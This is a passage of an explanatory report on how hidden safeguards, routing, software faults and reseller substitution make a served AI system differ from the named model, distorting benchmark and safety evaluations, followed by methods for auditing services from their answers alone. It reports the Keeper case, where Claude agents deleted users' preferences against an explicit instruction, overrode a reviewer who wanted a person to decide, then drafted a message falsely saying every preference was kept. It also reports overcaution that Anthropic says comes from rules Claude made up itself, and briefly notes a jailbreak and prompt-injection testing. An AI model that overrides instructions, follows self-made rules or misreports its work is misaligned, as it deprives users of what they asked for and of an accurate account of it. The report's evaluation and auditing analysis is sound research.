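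Reducing a model's reasoning budget does little harm when the budget is larger than the task needs. On the same olympiad, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 used about 42,000 tokens per attempt at low effort and 100,000 at the second-highest setting, but its scores differed by only 1.5 points. Fable 5 even did better at high effort than at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. The budget matters more for long tasks in which the model is still making progress when the budget runs out, as Mythos Preview was in AISI's network simulation.

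### Weakening every answer or only some

One formula covers all of these interventions. Let p_named be the probability that the named model gives a particular answer, p_altered the probability that the weakened version gives it, and q the share of requests that the weakened version handles. The user then sees

p_served = (1 − q)·p_named + q·p_altered

Cai and colleagues use this mixture, but with the shares labelled the other way round, to describe a provider that substitutes a cheaper model at random. If q is 1, every user always gets the weakened version, but if q is small, the answers look much like the named model's. The provider can also change q, for example by lowering it when requests look like an audit, or by always using the genuine model for known benchmark questions.

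If a safeguard classifier decides which answers to weaken, it weakens the answers to all flagged requests and no others. An average loss of one point could mean that every answer is slightly worse, or that 2% of requests lose 50 points each. A general benchmark would detect some of the first kind of loss, but could miss the second entirely if it contained no tasks that the classifier flags.

For scores, the calculation also has to account for which tasks get flagged. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench results, about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts switched visibly to Opus 4.8. A weighted average of Mythos 5's score (88.0%) and Opus 4.8's (82.7%) would be 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or about 86.9%, but Fable 5 scored 84.3%. If its unflagged attempts did as well as Mythos 5 did overall, the flagged ones must have scored about 70%.

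Chance may explain part of the difference. The flagged tasks may also have been harder than average, and Opus 4.8 had to take over work that another model had already begun. In either case, an evaluator could not have corrected the result using only q and the two models' overall scores.

### Why the weights can stay the same

A model's weights don't change when it answers a question. The server loads them once and uses them for millions of requests, but each request also passes through software that has access to the account, the time and the classifier's result. That software can set α to zero for one customer and to two for the next, attach or omit an adapter, or lower the reasoning limit for an hour. Routing and compression use other weights, but they also leave the named model's file unchanged, so comparing the file before and after would not reveal any of these changes.

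Training a weakness into the model would be slower and harder to undo than changing its behavior at inference time, and it would affect every user of those weights. Forethought argues that conditional changes at inference time would be far easier to hide than an undeclared change to the model's training goals, and notes that a company could introduce or withdraw them quickly.

Even openly announced parts of a served system change separately from the model. Anthropic says that its system prompts and classifier settings differ between products and that it updates them at different times from its models, so it describes its safety results for Fable 5 as a snapshot from early June 2026.

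## Where else has the model that answered differed from the model that was named?

Hidden limits like those on Fable 5 are only one reason a served system may differ from the model a user chose or an evaluator scored. Developers have also rerouted requests for safety reasons, released faulty software and entered a special version of a model in a public ranking. Resellers sell access under a famous model's name without showing what produces the answers.

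The evidence is strongest where the company responsible has confirmed the difference. Outside measurements can show that answers differ but usually can't show why, and individual complaints are weaker evidence still.

| Case | Cause | Evidence that the served system differed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Deliberate routing | Strong: OpenAI announced the routing and later explained it |
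| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Deliberate routing | Strong: OpenAI documented it |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Software faults | Strong: Anthropic published a technical account |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Product changes and a bug | Strong: Anthropic published an account |
| Llama 4 on LMArena, April 2025 | A special version for the ranking | Strong: Meta and LMArena both confirmed it |
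| Resellers, 2026 | Unknown | Moderate: answers differed from the official ones |
| Claude and machine-learning code, November 2026 | Alleged sabotage | Weak: a few cases without controls |

### Deliberate routing at OpenAI

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected.

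Late that month, users who had selected GPT-4o, an older model that many of them liked for its warmth, complained that another model was answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI had started testing the new routing system, which chose a model for each message. He said any switch was temporary and users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

OpenAI had disclosed the policy almost four weeks before the complaints, but users had to suspect a switch before they could ask about it. The case is a clear example of model substitution but hardly one of degradation, because OpenAI expected the reasoning model to handle these conversations better. A tester comparing how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to distress in the ChatGPT app might still have scored the same model under both names.

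In February 2026, OpenAI rerouted some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, its new programming model, to the older and weaker GPT-5.2. The rerouting was a safeguard against misuse in cybersecurity, and requests that looked suspicious could trigger it. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its programming tool, described this fallback and warned that legitimate security work could also trigger it. Users could verify their identity to regain access to the newer model.

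At first, however, Codex did not tell users when it had switched models. Some discovered the switch from the model name in the server's raw responses, and OpenAI then added a message to the tool. Before that, the arrangement was close to Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5, in which the policy was public but users were not told when it was applied to them. One difference is that technically skilled Codex users could find the switch in the server's responses.

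OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.3-Codex only through its own products, so outside testers without a special agreement had to use the affected route. If they ran security tasks in the first days without checking the raw responses, they could have recorded some of GPT-5.2's failures as failures of GPT-5.3-Codex. There is no public estimate of how many test results this affected.

### Faults at Anthropic in 2025

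In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was saving money at busy times. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company blamed three overlapping software faults and wrote that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

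The second fault was a wrong setting on servers with Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third was a bug in the compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes made the server drop the most likely token when it selected the top candidates for the next token.

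The misrouting was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a user's request, it was likely to handle the next ones too. This is worse for an evaluator than 16% of answers going wrong at random, because one tester's whole run might be affected while another's was clean. Repeating an affected run straight away would probably give the same wrong result, making a faulty score look reliable.

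Anthropic's own tests did not catch the problem. The company gave several reasons:

- Its benchmarks missed what users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen bad answers.
- The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

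If a developer with full access to its servers needed weeks to separate three faults, an outside tester who could see only the model's answers would have had little chance of separating them.

The account is strong evidence that the faults happened, because it is detailed and embarrassing to Anthropic. The company's claim that nobody weakened the model on purpose is harder to check, since only Anthropic can see the servers. Still, the faults described fit the complaints well, and at least one of them, Thai characters appearing in English text, would not save a developer any money.

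### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next wave of complaints was about Claude Code. According to Goldman, developers said Anthropic had quietly rolled out changes that made the tool worse. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the tool and its settings.

In early March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. Users could raise the setting, but many kept the default. Later that month, the company tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour by deleting Claude's older reasoning once. A bug caused it to be deleted at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

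In April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and removed the instruction.

These were the methods described earlier for weakening an answer (less reasoning, less context and a changed prompt), but Anthropic was trying to make the product faster or less wordy. The bug was an accident, but the company made the other two changes deliberately and misjudged how much they would weaken answers, so those two fall somewhere between a fault and covert degradation.

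The changes did not affect developers who called the models directly through the API. An evaluator who used Claude Code as the scaffold could therefore have measured a lower score in April than in February, while one who used a separate scaffold would have seen no change. Both would have reported results under the same model name.

### A better version for the ranking

In April 2025, by contrast, the tested version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick outperformed the released one. LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It uses the votes to calculate a rating for each model, similar to a chess rating. When Meta released its Llama 4 models, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place.

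The version on LMArena differed from the one people could download. Meta called it an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, but LMArena later said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version often wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena then added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

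This is one of the best-documented cases, because LMArena could test both versions in the same way. The experimental version had a style that voters liked, and voters may reward style more than accuracy, so the gap does not mean that it was much more capable.

In safety tests, a developer would instead have an incentive to submit a version that looks less dangerous. Nothing suggests that Meta did so here. But the case shows that a developer can give testers one version and the public another under nearly the same name, and that a short label in the announcement may not prevent confusion. LMArena later changed its rules to reduce the risk of a repeat.

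### Resellers

Many people reach frontier models through relays, also called resellers or shadow APIs, which pass a customer's request to a model provider and return the answer. Customers use relays because they may be cheaper, accept more convenient payment or work in countries where the developer does not offer its models. A relay can read and change everything that passes through it, and its operator can save money by using a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for.

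Researchers use relays too, which makes this a problem for published evaluations. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 shadow APIs used in 187 academic papers. It tested three of them against the official models and found performance differences of up to 47%. About 46% of its identity checks on the models failed. Three services are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the results cast doubt on any paper that relied on such a service without checking it.

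In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a larger sample of 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. The researchers asked factual questions that the official model answers correctly and several cheaper models get wrong. They flagged a relay if it answered significantly fewer questions correctly than the official API did in the same batch.

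They flagged at least one model at seven of the ten cheap relays and at two of the ten others. With only ten relays in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so a low price is only a plausible warning sign. The two flagged relays in the other group also show that paying full price doesn't guarantee getting the named model.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. The test flagged six services both times, while seven combinations gained or lost a flag. Some relays may have changed what they served, and some combinations may have been so close to the threshold that their results changed by chance. Either way, an evaluator who checks a relay once can't assume the result will still hold a few weeks later.

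Wu and colleagues also looked for problems that would not affect the accuracy of the answers. They screened 3,332 responses to programming and set-up questions for harmful packages or commands that a relay might have inserted, and confirmed none. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls (requests for the customer's software to run a tool) even though the instructions had switched tools off, but none did so in the second round.

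Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. The relays probably either added text to the requests or inflated the counts. At one service, the researchers could see from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens. If a relay added text, the customer was using a different served system even if the model was genuine, because the added text acts like a hidden prompt.

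None of this identifies the model that answered. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared how often models choose each option in simple multiple-choice prompts. They found that a changed system prompt or setting could make the genuine model fail the comparison, so a failure doesn't prove that the model was swapped. How often genuine models failed for this reason varied from model to model. Passing doesn't prove that a relay always uses the genuine model either, because it may do so only for likely test questions.

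The 20 relays were not a random sample either. The researchers found them through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches, and left out services that required cryptocurrency, a large deposit or a language other than English. Unreliable relays could be more or less common among the excluded services. The researchers also sent every request from the United States.

The measurements are good evidence that some relays deliver something different from the official API. They provide little evidence about what developers do, since developers have other incentives and more to lose. An evaluator can avoid most of the risk by buying access directly from the developer, if the developer sells it.

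### The accusations of November 2026

In late November 2026, many developers claimed that Claude was secretly undermining their work, especially in machine learning. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, said Claude models tried to sabotage AI research at every stage, according to El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that the complaints covered a range of uses, not just AI research.

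Two people published details. One was an artist known as Astropulse, who makes the Retro Diffusion image models. He posted pictures from two pixel-art models he had built, one with Claude and one with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The Claude-built model still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the Gemini-built one produced clean images after 4,000. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that he accused Claude of ignoring explicit instructions, slowing the training and withholding high-resolution examples from the image model. He had noticed nothing wrong because the software had passed its tests.

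The comparison has no proper control. Astropulse showed one project from each assistant, and a single machine-learning project can fail because of one bad design decision. He also ran the comparison after reading other people's claims of sabotage. A fairer test would give both assistants the same specification several times and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which assistant produced them. It would also include similar work unrelated to AI, because a model that does equally badly there is probably just making mistakes.

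The other detailed complaint came from Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper. He used Gemini 4 Neon to check the company's code for subtle sabotage by Anthropic's models. According to Neon's output, Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone and had intentionally sabotaged a model for estimating IQ.

The question was leading. A model told to look for sabotage may describe an ordinary bug as sabotage, and Kozloski did not report asking Neon the same question about code written by people or by Neon itself. Neon is also a rival company's product, but the wording of the question is probably the more serious problem. An audit of this kind can at most find faulty code, not establish why it is faulty.

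Keeper's work logs are better evidence. According to the company's published timeline, its machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later, one of Claude's helper agents labeled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another soon did the same with skin tone. On 22 October, a review agent wrote that a person should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway. In November, Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was included.

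Keeper says about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences. The code dropped a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes too. Freedom Bunker adds that the same rule removed preferences for features the system did not track, such as freckles.

If the logs are accurate, Claude disobeyed an instruction and misinformed the customer, which is a serious failure. But Keeper published only a timeline summarised by Neon and four redacted extracts, and nobody outside the company appears to have examined the full records. The logs are also not evidence of a hidden restriction on AI research. There is no obvious reason why a safeguard against frontier AI development would delete skin-tone preferences from a dating service, but a model that was overcautious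 about discrimination might well do so.

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed much of the behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude keeps following rules it made up during a long task. He said this also happens outside AI research, El Observador reports. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, adds that Anthropic sees such problems in its own projects.

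Some users had offered Claude's apologies as proof. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, replied that asking a model proves nothing, because a model confronted after a disappointing session will usually apologise even if its original choice was reasonable. The same objection applies when a model denies sabotage.

Anthropic's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because the company has an interest in the answer. A statement about how it trained Claude also would not by itself rule out a change made while the model is running. The June safeguard worked that way. Arbus acknowledged that episode and called it a mistake that Anthropic had quickly fixed. Breunig thinks the company has lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI, which may explain why the accusations spread so fast.

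Outdated information added to the confusion. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described the hidden limits from June in the present tense, more than five months after Anthropic withdrew them. Arbus said some of the criticism rested on outdated information like this.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and, according to Playtech, acknowledged that it had used training to limit some abilities that could speed up AI development. The company said this did not affect ordinary programming. The restriction can't have caused Keeper to lose its preferences, because Claude deleted them in October and the code change lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author. It might explain some complaints from machine-learning researchers who used Fable 5.2, but nobody has published a test that separates its effect from ordinary errors.

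Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that, according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.2 gave up without running a single experiment in 63% of research tests. A user who didn't know this could easily take such a failure for sabotage.

Unlike in the other cases, when a limit is built in by training, the model that answers is the one named, so there is no switch to record and no flagged request to announce. Such a limit may also be harder to measure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, so the limit presumably affects both, and a tester with access to Mythos 5.2 would still have no unrestricted version for comparison.

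## How much can hidden degradation change an evaluation's result?

The effect on a score depends on how many of the test's tasks the degradation affects and how much worse the model does on them. Nobody has published either number for the hidden safeguard on Fable 5. Invented figures can still show how the error arises, and Fable 5's visible fallback provides some real figures.

### The size of the error

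Suppose a model would normally pass 60% of the tasks in a test. The developer secretly weakens its answers on 30% of the tasks, and the model passes only 20% of those. If the affected tasks are no harder than the others, the tester sees

0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 20% = 48%

The score is 12 points too low. More generally,

error = s · (v − d)

where s is the share of tasks affected, v is the pass rate the model would normally have on those tasks, and d is its pass rate on them after the weakening. In the example, that is 0.30 × (60 − 20) = 12 points.

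Running the test more often doesn't remove this error. With 1,000 independent runs, the 95% margin of sampling error around 48% is about 3 points either way, so the tester would be confident in a number that is 12 points below the true 60%.

A tester who knows which tasks the developer weakened the model on can score only the others, which gives 60%. This is a fair estimate of the score the model would get on the whole test without the degradation, if the affected tasks are of typical difficulty.

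A tester who knows only the share has to settle for a range. If the weakening never turns a failure into a pass, the true rate can't be lower than the observed 48%. It is highest if the model failed every affected task but would normally have passed them all, which adds the full 30 points. The true rate therefore lies between 48% and 78%:

observed ≤ true ≤ observed + s (and never more than 100%)

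If the tester doesn't know the share either, s could be as high as 100%, and the score gives no upper limit. Apart from sampling error, a score of 48% still supports the claim that the model can do at least 48% of the tasks. But a safety evaluation often has to show that the model can't do something, and no score can show that by itself. Even with a score of zero, a tester who wants to conclude that the model would pass at most 5% of the tasks needs a reason to believe that the developer weakened the model on at most 5% of them.

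The lower limit can fail too, because weakening a model sometimes raises its score. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, did best on the programming benchmark FrontierCode at medium effort. At higher effort, the model made more unrequested changes, which the benchmark counts as failures. A hidden cut in its reasoning could therefore have raised its score. Such gains are probably uncommon in capability tests, but they mean the range depends on the kind of task.

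### A small share of traffic can be a large share of a test

Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic is little help in predicting how much it would affect a test of AI research and development. Suppose a developer handles 10 million requests and weakens 3,000 of them, which is 0.03%. If an evaluator sent 1,000 requests about building pretraining pipelines, all of them could be among the 3,000.

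The traffic average includes the emails, essays and ordinary programming people use the model for, while a benchmark on a restricted subject consists mostly of requests the safeguard targets. The table gives the shares for Fable 5's visible safeguards. The figures for all sessions, Terminal-Bench and ExploitBench come from Anthropic, and the others from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

| Traffic or test | Share on which Fable 5's visible safeguards acted |
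|---|---|
| All Fable 5 sessions | Under 5% |
| Intelligence Index (ten mixed tests) | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 9% of questions |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming) | 20.9% of attempts |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks with tools) | About 35% of tasks |
| ExploitBench (software attacks) | 99% of attempts |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding programs) | 100% |

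An evaluator can't always predict from a benchmark's purpose whether a safeguard will affect it. In ProgramBench, the model gets a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. This isn't a test of hacking, but Anthropic writes that this kind of work falls within the category its cybersecurity classifiers block, so it published no separate score for Fable 5.

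When Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's score on GPQA Diamond fell by almost 38 points. The same change lowered its score on the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

The hidden safeguard may have acted on a much smaller share of AI research tests than these visible safeguards did of tests in their own areas. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 ranked first on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems that includes some machine-learning research, such as designing new training optimizers. If the hidden safeguard was active in those runs, it didn't lower the overall score enough to keep Fable 5 out of first place. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the safeguard was active or give a separate result for the research problems.

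### Long tasks are more exposed

An agent working on a long task gives the safeguard many chances to act. If the chance of a trigger at each step is r, the chance of at least one trigger in n steps is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If r = 0.5%, this is about 5% for a 10-step task, 22% for a 50-step task and 63% for a 200-step task.

The formula assumes that the classifier triggers independently at each step. A real classifier responds to the subject, so some tasks will trigger it almost at once and others never will. For the same average rate per step, fewer tasks would be affected overall, but an evaluation with only sensitive tasks would be affected much more than the formula predicts. On ExploitBench, each attempt could run for up to 300 turns, but the flags came after 27 on average.

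The damage also depends on how long the intervention lasts. If the developer weakens a single step, the agent may notice the mistake and recover. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs, once a flag was raised, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the attempt, so an early flag affected almost all of the work.

Suppose each step again has a 0.5% chance of a trigger, and a trigger always makes the run fail. A model that would normally pass a 10-step task 95% of the time would pass it 90% of the time. If it would normally pass a 200-step task half the time, it would pass only 18% of the time. A tester would see a model that handles short tasks well and struggles with long ones, the same pattern that an ordinary limit on ability produces.

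This can greatly shorten METR's 50% time horizon. Take METR's curve with β = 1, and assume that a task at the true horizon h takes 200 steps and that the number of steps grows in proportion to the human time t. The chance of success is then

p(t) = 0.995^(200t/h) / (1 + t/h)

This falls to one half when t is about 0.37h, so a model with a true horizon of 10 hours would appear to have a horizon of about 3.7 hours. METR's fitted value would differ somewhat, because the distorted curve no longer has the shape METR fits.

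### Underestimated danger

The cybersecurity results in Anthropic's June system card show how far a diverted test could mislead a safety evaluator. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. It didn't publish separate scores for Fable 5, because the classifiers fired consistently in all these tests and the fallback made Fable 5's performance "nearly identical to Opus 4.8". An outside tester of Fable 5 would therefore have measured roughly Opus 4.8's scores.

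| Test | What the score counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 (roughly Fable 5 with fallback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Average number of milestones reached, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model at least gained the ability to corrupt memory by writing to it | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known vulnerabilities reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

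Without a notice of the fallback, the tester would have concluded that Anthropic's new model was no better at attacking software than the one the company already sold. The new model would have seemed good at reproducing known flaws but rarely able to turn them into working attacks. But without the safeguards, the same weights produced working attacks in almost nine out of ten attempts on Firefox.

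Reading the logs might have made the mistake worse. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained control of a processor register, which is about halfway to a full exploit, but rarely got further. To a reviewer, the model would seem to have reached the limit of its skill.

The error is less than 6 points on CyberGym, where the older model was already strong. A tester who used only CyberGym would have badly misjudged how dangerous the model is, even though the error in the score was fairly small.

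The lower scores might not have changed the formal risk rating. Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers for cybersecurity, and the company placed even the unrestricted Mythos 5 in the lower one. But Anthropic added the new safeguards because of how well Mythos 5 did in these tests. A regulator who had seen only the diverted results would have had little reason to ask for those safeguards.

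Blocking the requests would have been less misleading than passing them to a weaker model. In its launch post, Anthropic reports that when it ran cybersecurity tests with Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests, the classifiers prevented any progress. *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (VibecodedThis, 2026) gives the scores from Anthropic's chart as 0.0 on all four tests, including CyberGym. Few testers would believe that a new flagship model had scored zero where its predecessor scored 78%, but a score close to the predecessor's would be much easier to believe.

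These results measure the effect of a visible switch to one model. The original safeguard for AI development was going to use other methods, such as steering, and its effect could have been larger or smaller.

### Reversed rankings

A ranking reverses when the error is larger than the leading model's true advantage, so even a small error can reverse a close ranking. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%. Mythos 5 led it by 4.6 points, but Fable 5 led it by only 0.9 because the safeguards acted on 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts and lowered its score by 3.7 points. At the same loss per affected attempt, GPT-5.5 would have outscored Fable 5 if the safeguards had acted on more than about 26% of attempts.

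Safeguards also lowered the next version's score. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 tasks, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The company's Claude Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so the safeguards cut the new model's lead over Opus 5 from 8.6 points to 3.5.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote on Anthropic's launch page, in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". paddo points out that the benchmark's listed subjects, such as physics simulation, formal proofs and GPU performance, don't include cybersecurity. The list describes the benchmark's emphasis and may not cover every task, but it suggests many of these interventions were false positives.

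An outside tester might not have noticed anything. Each score had a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap was only about twice the standard error of the difference. Without the footnote, someone with both scores could reasonably have attributed much of the gap to chance.

Degradation often leaves the ranking of models unchanged. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports scores of 22.0% and 24.0% when the diverted tasks are included. GPT-5.5 was ahead either way, but including those tasks doubled its lead to two percentage points. Fable 5 also kept first place on the Intelligence Index despite fallbacks during that evaluation.

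### Failures and variance wrongly blamed on the model

Reliability tests repeat the same task, so a restriction applied to only some runs can make a consistent model look erratic. Suppose a model normally passes a task 90% of the time, but the developer weakens it in a random 30% of runs, and it passes only 20% of those. Its overall pass rate drops to 69%, and its chance of passing five times in a row drops from 59% to 16%.

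If the same task triggers the restriction every time, the model will fail consistently, which will look like a real gap in its skills. If the restriction depends on the customer's account, one laboratory might measure a score of 90% and another 20%. Each might then suspect a mistake in the other's scaffold.

When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection with the production safeguards on, some of the failures came from another model, according to results collected by paddo. In one coding test with a strong attacker, the safeguards diverted 64% of the requests to a fallback model. All of the successful attacks came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In a computer-use test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks ran on a fallback model.

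A tester who had no record of the switches would have counted all of these as weaknesses of Fable 5.1. Even a tester who has the record can't conclude that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack. The safeguards may have diverted the requests that were hardest to resist, so the diverted requests aren't directly comparable to the ones Fable 5.1 answered.

Users made a similar mistake in July, when Fable 5 returned after its suspension and many complained that it had become dumber. According to paddo, the benchmark operator BridgeBench reran its tests and found that the weights were unchanged. A classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

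### The opposite error

An evaluator who tests only the unrestricted version can be just as wrong about the product. Mythos 5, the unrestricted version, scored 88.4% on Firefox, but the public can't use it. It also scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, far above the 55.56% that Vals AI calculated for Fable 5 without the fallback.

Unrestricted tests can also make a product look slightly safer than it is. Anthropic ran simulated conversations with the complete Fable 5.1 system, including all its classifiers and the fallback to other models. The system behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 because the fallback models were less well aligned and answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused, although these weaker models could also give less effective help with anything harmful. A test of Mythos 5.1 alone would have overstated both the product's abilities and its good behaviour.

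Testing the product avoids these errors, but the result may soon be out of date. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic had said at launch that it would keep narrowing the safeguards.

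### Is the served product all that matters?

The degraded score is arguably the correct one, because users never receive the model without its restrictions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* comes close to this view, arguing that evaluators should report what developers can count on in practice. This is mostly right for someone deciding whether to buy access, since a score that left out every restricted task would overstate what the customer gets.

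But an average can mislead buyers too. In the example at the start, the tester measured 48%, but a customer whose work never triggers the restriction would get 60%, and one whose work always triggers it would get 20%. An evaluator can publish both figures if the restriction is visible, as Agents' Last Exam did by reporting separate scores for diverted tasks. Kapoor objected in June that evaluators can't separate the two when the restriction is hidden.

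The objection is much weaker for dangerous capabilities, because people may get around the safeguards. Anthropic reports that AISI's testers found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within a few hours that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, so the safeguards do provide substantial protection. But safety assessors have to consider what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed, and a score taken with them working doesn't measure that.

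Some people can also use the model without those safeguards, as Anthropic's vetted partners do with Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. An evaluator who had unknowingly tested Opus 4.8 instead would underestimate what such a state could do with that access.

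## Can a tester detect degradation from the answers alone?

An outside tester who suspects a hidden change can compare answers from the service under test with a reference sample of answers from the unaltered model. If the same served system produced both sets, they should differ only by chance. Researchers call this black-box auditing because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs.

Comparing a single pair of answers reveals little, because models generate text partly at random and rarely answer the same prompt identically twice. The tester has to collect many answers and check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. A good test has a low false-alarm rate (it rarely flags an honest service) and high power (it usually flags a service that has changed). Most of the studies below aim for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

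### Model equality testing

Several later methods build on model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). In their main experiment, 25 prompts each contained a fragment of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages, and the model had to continue it for up to 50 tokens. The tester collects about ten continuations per prompt from each source, or 250 per source, using the same settings. The similarity of two continuations is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates a distance between the two sets, the maximum mean discrepancy:

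distance = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match in 12 positions, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

To find out whether a distance of 6 is unusually large, the tester mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates the distance between them. After perhaps 1,000 shuffles, the tester knows how large the distance gets by chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester flags the service.

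Gao and colleagues tested whether answers alone could reveal changes to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% for copies that were compressed or had a watermark (a statistical pattern that makes the text traceable). The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit copies from full-precision ones. In a separate experiment with 13 models, it detected nearly every swap of one model for another, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

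The researchers then audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models, with a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

A flag shows only that the answers differ, and they may not be worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two services accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. The test's power also depends on what has changed. When Cai and colleagues used it to look for 8-bit copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when the copy wrote every answer.

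### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but also requires a full working copy of the genuine model. It works as follows:

1. The tester sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the service, once each.
2. The local copy answers each prompt 100 times.
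3. The local copy scores every answer by how predictable it finds the words. A token gets rank 1 if the copy considered it the most likely next token, rank 2 if it was the second most likely, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
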